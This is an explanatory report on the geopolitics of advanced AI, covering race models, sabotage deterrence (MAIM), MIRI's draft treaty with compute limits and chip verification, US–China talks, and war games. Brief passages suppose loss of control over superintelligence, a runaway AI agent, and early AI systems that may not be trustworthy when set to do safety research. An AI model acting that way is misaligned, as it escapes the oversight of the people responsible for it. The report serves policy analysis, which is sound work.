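| What it shares | Example | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
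|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Subsidised computing, training for engineers | Recipients can build their own models | Dangerous abilities may spread |
| Access to finished models | Lower prices in poor countries | Fairly easy to arrange | Misuse and dependence |
| Financial proceeds | A global fund that owns shares in AI companies | Recipients choose how to spend the money | Companies and states may refuse to pay |

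A leading state has selfish reasons to share access. It can win customers and allies that might otherwise choose Chinese technology, or make access conditional on safety standards. It can also spread defensive tools, which protects its own banks and networks when they connect to foreign ones. Rivals that expect part of the gains have less to lose from coming second, so they have less reason to take risks to come first.

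These reasons favour different terms. A government that wants influence will prefer to offer online access, because it can withdraw it later. But a rival is unlikely to slow down in exchange for a benefit that its competitor can cancel, so reassuring it requires something harder to take back, such as model weights, installed chips or shares in a company. Countries that want self-determination prefer those too, for the same reason. The American arrangements of 2025 and 2026 are much better suited to gaining influence than to reassuring rivals, and none of them shares profits with poorer countries.

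There may be little profit to share yet. As long as Amazon, Google and Meta together spend more cash than they bring in, a fund that owned their shares would depend mostly on rising share prices. Clare and colleagues also raise the possibility that markets will widen access considerably without intervention, since prices are falling and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. This is most plausible for ordinary uses such as translation and tutoring, and less plausible for restricted cyber models, which companies and governments withhold from customers who would pay for them.

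## Would rival states race, sabotage each other or make a deal?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, but not to limit what either of them built. Instead of agreeing to limits, each could try to develop advanced AI first or sabotage the other's projects. Most research on these choices assumes that AI will become powerful enough to decide the balance of power between states, and much of the disagreement is about what that implies.

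### How a race reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

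A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have abilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and the hostility between them, e, is 0.5. The stronger team's safety level will equal its lead divided by e, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to take the extra risk. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker team would do better by overtaking. With e = 1, the stronger team's safety level would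 be only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the calculation is different. Abilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is an extra chance x of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the probability of that is 1 ÷ n. Each team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

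s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
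| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility always reduces the risk, as does a higher µ, which makes ability matter more and cutting corners matter less. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

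More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a definite reason to cut corners. American and Chinese companies publish their test scores, so they are closer to the last column than to the first. But the teams in the model can use information only to compete, whereas governments that wanted an agreement could also use it to check that the other side was keeping to the terms.

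The model also assumes that every team judges the risk correctly and that working safely always slows a team down. A government that underestimated the danger would take more risk than the model predicts, while a company whose customers wanted reliable AI might take less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is losing a race might try to stop the leader instead of taking more risks itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that states would do this and that the threat of it could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

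The argument for deterrence starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it succeeds and keeps control, or may cause a catastrophe for all if it loses control. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it has reason to sabotage the project or threaten to. The rival expects this and holds back. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat alone could be enough to deter the rival.

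*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and "model poisoning", or secretly corrupting a model, to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Both did damage, but neither was decisive at the first attempt. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges, and the Germans restarted heavy water production in Norway within months of a commando raid in February 1943.

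The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and damage it. According to the newsletter, both would also need clear rules on escalation, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that states could meet these conditions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence needs some level of progress that a rival can detect, and can interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence. Nobody has agreed on such a threshold. If a state set it low, it would be threatening ordinary commercial development, and if it set it high, it might act too late. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work.)

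Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which model it is training or whether it is serving customers instead. Small experiments and runs spread over several sites would be harder to detect, and destroying a building would not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere. An attack may also lead a state to hide its work better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme that was harder to find.

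Trying to stop a rival's AI project could also start a war. If better security made covert sabotage impossible, the only option left would be physical attack, which would be much more likely to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think a race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules are much less clear. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first based on an intelligence estimate that may be wrong, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an obvious attack.

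States could also mistake accidents for sabotage. DeepSeek's training runs on Huawei chips failed for ordinary technical reasons, but Chinese officials might well have suspected an American attack if the United States and China had been threatening to sabotage each other.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), also objects that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to prevent it is self-defence. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as its strategic importance becomes clear. They also argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead into permanent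 supremacy. In their view, threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and the task is to make them less dangerous.

That last reply is persuasive about why a government would act, but the government would also need to know when to act. A frightened state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what states might attempt than as a way to keep the peace, unless they first agree on what to reveal to each other.

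### Why winning the race might be self-defeating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the case for a race and argues that they are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The advantage would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since otherwise even a much weaker state could threaten to destroy American cities.

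If all this is true, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it was finished, hoping that a limited cyber or conventional strike would not lead to all-out war. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but that would contradict the assumption that they are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States could easily lose.

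Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, and that a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control it. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA. Even if people kept control, the few who directed the system would have enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably incompatible with democratic checks.

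A race could also make existing disputes worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so such a war would damage both sides' AI industries.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative.

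| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, it would need to be at least 67% sure. If racing alone were worth 4, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

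Other models support both sides. In ordinary investment theory, the more a company could lose from a mistake, the more reason it has to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this fails when a disaster would hit everyone and the winner would gain a large advantage. A state that waits gives up that advantage and can still suffer a disaster its rival causes, so both states race however large the disaster might be. But that reasoning is much weaker if each state expects the other to stop when it does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

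### Could a lead buy enough time?

Supporters of a race, including Aschenbrenner, reply that a country with a large lead can slow down near the end to make its system safe without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, because in it the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. The supporters' reply is the best reason to think the trap can be avoided, since they accept that superintelligence is dangerous and offer a way to deal with the danger.

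How much this helps depends on how long the lead is and how much time the safety work needs. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think making superintelligence safe may take decades. A more optimistic plan is to have AI systems do years of safety research in a few months. Scher and colleagues say this might work if the developer were cautious enough, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy.

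Trying to extend a lead can also reduce safety. In the example with two teams, the leader's safety was 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If a crash programme increased the lead to 0.4 but frightened the rival enough to raise hostility to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.4. The model leaves out sabotage and war, which would tempt a rival more as it fell further behind. A national lead also doesn't stop American companies from racing each other, which is one reason some people want a single national project.

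The reply is therefore strongest for a country that already has a lead and can use it without alarming its rivals. It is a much weaker reason to start a crash programme. It also does little to address the concentration of power, because the people in charge would have just as much power over a safe system.

The trap applies only if the military advantage would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman note that the dominant aim in US politics is a general technological lead, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many countries' economies, their argument is much weaker, but so is the argument for racing.

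### Does the leader's advantage keep growing?

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al., 2025) considers what would happen if rapid progress continued and states made no agreement. It argues that access to the best AI would outweigh nearly every other difference between countries. Once AI did most AI research, the best model would also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage could only grow.

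They expect one of three endings. One superpower may gain unchallengeable dominance. A superpower about to lose may attack while it still can, starting a major war. Or somebody may lose control of a powerful system, possibly causing human extinction. On their own, medium-sized countries could neither compete with the superpowers nor deter them. They would have to hope that a superpower won without a war, kept control of its AI and respected their independence.

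Amadori and colleagues start from many of the same premises as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, but they expect the threatened state's reaction to lead to war instead of mutual restraint. Much depends on when that state acts. Early covert sabotage might delay a rival's project without starting a war, while a state that waited until it was nearly defeated might see a large attack as its only option.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet show a lead that keeps growing. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and distillation lets competitors copy part of each advance. But people still did or directed most of the research at that time. If automated research sped up faster than its results leaked out, the gap could start to widen. A company could also keep a model that automates research to itself, which would make it harder to copy. Whether a lead grows or shrinks is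 probably the most important thing to find out, because a state that expects to catch up has much less reason to attack.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council. They would need other countries to join, because a halt by those two alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

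The draft limits the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The times in the table assume that each H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and averages half that speed. The larger cluster has as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025.

| Size of run | Rule above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two weeks | Under two minutes |
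| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | About four years | Under three hours |

Because of these times, the draft would let people keep small groups of chips but require any group larger than about 16 H100s, worth some $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence, tip-offs and inspections at short notice, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the large facilities. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were running an existing model, which the agreement would allow, or training a new one.

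The draft does not rely on voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons shows the risk. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and materials, but inspectors later found gaps, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

Even a small omission from a country's declared chips would matter. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, a declaration that left out 5% of them would hide 100,000. In one cluster, these could complete a banned training run in under six hours, and one a hundred times larger in a little over three weeks. They would also draw roughly 150 megawatts, judging by xAI's Colossus cluster, so a government would find them hard to hide unless it spread them over many sites. The same calculation applies to hidden American chips,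 and the United States has far more to account for.

A country could break the agreement without a hidden stock by expelling the inspectors and training models on the chips in its monitored facilities. The other side would have only hours or weeks to react, an interval that arms controllers call the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran extended the breakout time from a few months to about a year, mainly by removing most of Iran's working centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place so people can keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the supply chain could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose the milder version because it costs less. They believe that good verification and a firm willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

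The draft also restricts research, because better methods would eventually make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as good as a banned run of 10^24 FLOP does today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Governments would enforce the restriction by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

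This is the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to verify, since a researcher can work on an idea without a large cluster. The draft also depends on governments stopping before a dangerous model exists. If existing models could already do much of the research, governments would also have to monitor how people used them, which Scher and colleagues admit would be far more invasive.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could end with action to disrupt a forbidden project. The treaty therefore keeps the threat of sabotage but adds agreed limits and inspections, so that states would have better reasons for carrying out the threat and fewer false alarms. That is a significant improvement over MAIM without an agreement, although a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre would still be dangerous.

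Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding limits later.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the US and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’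 for advancing AI*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not drift towards global governance.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

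Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

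VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves whatever the machine proposes would arguably satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

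None of these steps limits AI development. Neither country has promised to cap the size of a training run, declare its chips, restrict research or delay a model. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". The second remark is close to the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman think makes a race so dangerous.

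The incident channel could still be useful, because it lets each government explain that a runaway AI agent or a failed system was an accident. This would help most in the situation critics of MAIM fear, where a state has to decide quickly whether it is under attack. Exchanging test methods might also give the two countries a common way to describe dangerous abilities, which any later limit would need.

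The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972. By then each could count the other's missile silos from space. States can also count data centres by satellite, but they would need inspectors inside to verify a limit on AI training.

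## How well have forecasts and war games predicted what governments do?

War games about AI anticipated several of the measures that governments and companies took in 2025 and 2026, but were less accurate about what would lead to them. In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. A game can be useful without being a good forecast, because players can learn a lot from a crisis that never happens.

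### What players did

Intelligence Rising is a board game about a race to build advanced AI. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In structured interviews, three of its senior facilitators looked back on 43 games played over four years. Teams often reached international agreements but then had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Because these findings come from interviews, they show which patterns recurred but not how often players nationalised a company or signed a treaty.

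RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and cast players as the US president's senior advisers. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 hours playing them, which implies about 13 people per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

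*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same crisis game. Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or classified data, but none of the measures in RAND's summary amounts to a government takeover.

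Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The longer players expected the advantage of being first to last, the more seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. RAND's summary does not give the number of players on each side.

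Other exercises in the series dealt with emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs in which players acted as a committee of the president's top security officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed a biological scenario, proposed that the government monitor how dangerous capabilities spread, improve early warning of outbreaks and strengthen its counterintelligence. A government could take these steps whether or not it controlled the AI companies.

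The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs longer games. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* quotes a player who said they lasted more than six hours, but who thought a different game of an hour and a half had taught them about as much. In one version, the US leadership is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than participants expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause development. In another, China is the worried and competent power, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. An agreement in the first version is weak evidence that real governments would reach one, because the organisers gave the United States a leadership that wanted it.

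### The Canadian scenarios

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed what AI might look like in 2030.

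The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition to get 30 possible futures. They chose a few for discussion and favoured extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them, so the scenarios were not meant as a forecast. The scenarios included superintelligence that people could control, for example, although the organisers thought such control highly unlikely.

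In one scenario, several private companies controlled superintelligence. Some participants expected governments to try to nationalise it once its strategic importance became clear, and the group recommended working out agreements on nationalisation beforehand. Another scenario began with the US and Chinese governments in control of their countries' merged AI companies. The organisers assumed this takeover, so it is not a prediction by the participants.

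The closest match with later events came from a discussion of a single superintelligence under American control. The group agreed that many people would be able to pay for access, but that the owner would keep the most advanced and dangerous uses for itself. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos in 2026 was similar, except that it shared the restricted model with selected outsiders. The summary of the discussion also came out in 2026, after participants had commented on a draft, so hindsight may have influenced which remarks were included.

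### Betting on nationalisation

Forecasting platforms give probabilities, which are easier to check than a discussion. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* was a question about whether the US government would own at least 5% of one of those companies or xAI by 2026. A deal like the government's with Intel would have counted. In December 2025 the probability was 10%, though only a handful of people had traded on the question, using play money. By December 2026 the government had reportedly discussed a stake in OpenAI but had not taken one.

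A 5% stake is far short of nationalisation. Older questions on the platform, from 2025 or earlier, were about nationalisation itself. Traders saw a 42% chance that the government would nationalise a top US AI company by 2030, and a 45% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise any frontier AI company by 2035. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 42% chance over the five years from 2025 is about 10% a year, and at that rate the chance by 2035 would be 66% for the United States alone. The gap suggests that few people had compared the two forecasts.

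The definition also matters. A similar question excluded arrangements like the government's relationship with military contractors, so most of the gradual control that Cheng and Katzke describe would not have counted, however much power it gave officials.

Other markets estimated the effects of something the government had already done. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one market's forecast of the company's value at its public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Astral Codex Ten attributed the recovery partly to Anthropic's good prospects in court. Anthropic later won in California but lost in Washington. The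 traders still seem to have been right that the designation would not ruin the company, since federal agencies were using Mythos within months.

### Predictions and events

The table compares earlier predictions and recommendations with what had happened by December 2026. The last row covers some important predictions that cannot yet be tested.

| Prediction | Who expected or recommended it | What happened | Result |
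|---|---|---|---|
| A single US government project | Aschenbrenner (2024), by 2027 or 2028 | The government neither merged nor took over AI companies | Not yet |
| Step-by-step control of private companies | Cheng and Katzke (2024) | Orders against Anthropic and a voluntary accord, but no licensing law or government board seats at AI companies | Partly occurred |
| Export control of models | Participants in the Ottawa workshop (2025), who called export controls necessary between rival states | An order stopped foreigners' access to two models for 18 days | Occurred |
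| Voluntary commitments | RAND's players (2025), who wanted a framework for government and companies to work together | Six companies agreed deadlines under the September accord | Occurred |
| US–China agreement | Teams in Intelligence Rising, repeatedly | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits on development | Partly occurred |
| Sabotage of a rival's superintelligence project | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) | No known project has come close enough to provoke it, and covert sabotage might look like an accident | Untestable |

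The two predictions that came true took little foresight, and the second only partly matched events. Seven AI companies had already made voluntary promises at the White House in July 2023, so more were likely to follow. Export controls on models were already part of US policy in early 2025 through the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The participants in Ottawa were discussing how to keep technology from a rival superpower, whereas the June 2026 order came from an allied government and cut off Canadians as well.

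Cheng and Katzke did better because they predicted gradual government control, a more specific claim, when many people expected either a Manhattan Project or very little government involvement. But they got the timing wrong. In their hypothetical scenario, the government places liaison officers in AI companies in 2027. The actual government stopped the sale of a frontier model in 2026, before it had officials inside any AI company.

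Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true by the end of 2028, but nationalisation would now have to happen quickly. In 2026 people were still only arguing for it, as Schneier and Sanders did in August. A nationalisation law is harder to pass in a Congress partly hostile to the president, though a frightening breakthrough could change that.

In RAND's scenario, a fictional company asked Washington for help. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was almost the reverse, because the government made a demand of the company. The organisers wanted to study a decision about AGI, so they had no particular reason to include a dispute over contract terms. Still, a player who had practised only RAND's scenario would have been poorly prepared for the dispute with Anthropic.

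### Why the games are weak evidence

Unlike heads of government, war-game players risk neither an election nor a war, and they usually say what they think the government ought to do. RAND's players sensibly wanted the United States to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claims about AGI were true, but this was a poor prediction of what the real government did, which was to let its testing centre grow weaker.

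Even real officials may not act on what they learn from a game. In September 1964 senior US officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, took part in Sigma II, a war game about Vietnam. It suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up the war in the South. The United States began sustained bombing six months later, with Bundy's support.

Designers also decide what players can do and what happens as a result. The player of the AI Futures game complained that the results depended on how quickly the game master could make up rulings for unusual moves. The numbers designers choose can quickly become outdated. RAND chose $200 billion to represent an alarming national effort by China, but Amazon alone plans more capital spending than that in 2026.

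There are also fewer independent results than the number of games suggests. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike because players get the same facts and options. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m the average number per scenario and ρ the correlation between runs of the same scenario. RAND's 52 runs of nine scenarios give an m of about 5.8. If ρ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 52 runs would be worth about 15 independent ones. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, they would be worth nine.

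The formula does not cover ideas that pass from one exercise to another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Cheng and Katzke as well as Aschenbrenner on the possibility that governments will nationalise or merge AI companies. They adapted their scenarios from a background paper that participants had received in advance, so the participants who said nationalisation was likely may have been repeating a prediction they had just read. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking players for written probabilities before the briefing. They could also make the games easier to compare by publishing every team's moves.

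The largest limitation is that most of the exercises concern AGI or superintelligence, while the events of 2026 concerned weaker models. Officials treated Mythos as a dangerous tool for cyberattacks, which is a reason to control who uses it but not much of a reason to take over the company. In RAND's exercise, players favoured a more aggressive response if they believed that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first, and they accepted that this would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. A government that has not nationalised anything in 2026 might still do so if its leaders came to believe that AGI would give such an advantage.
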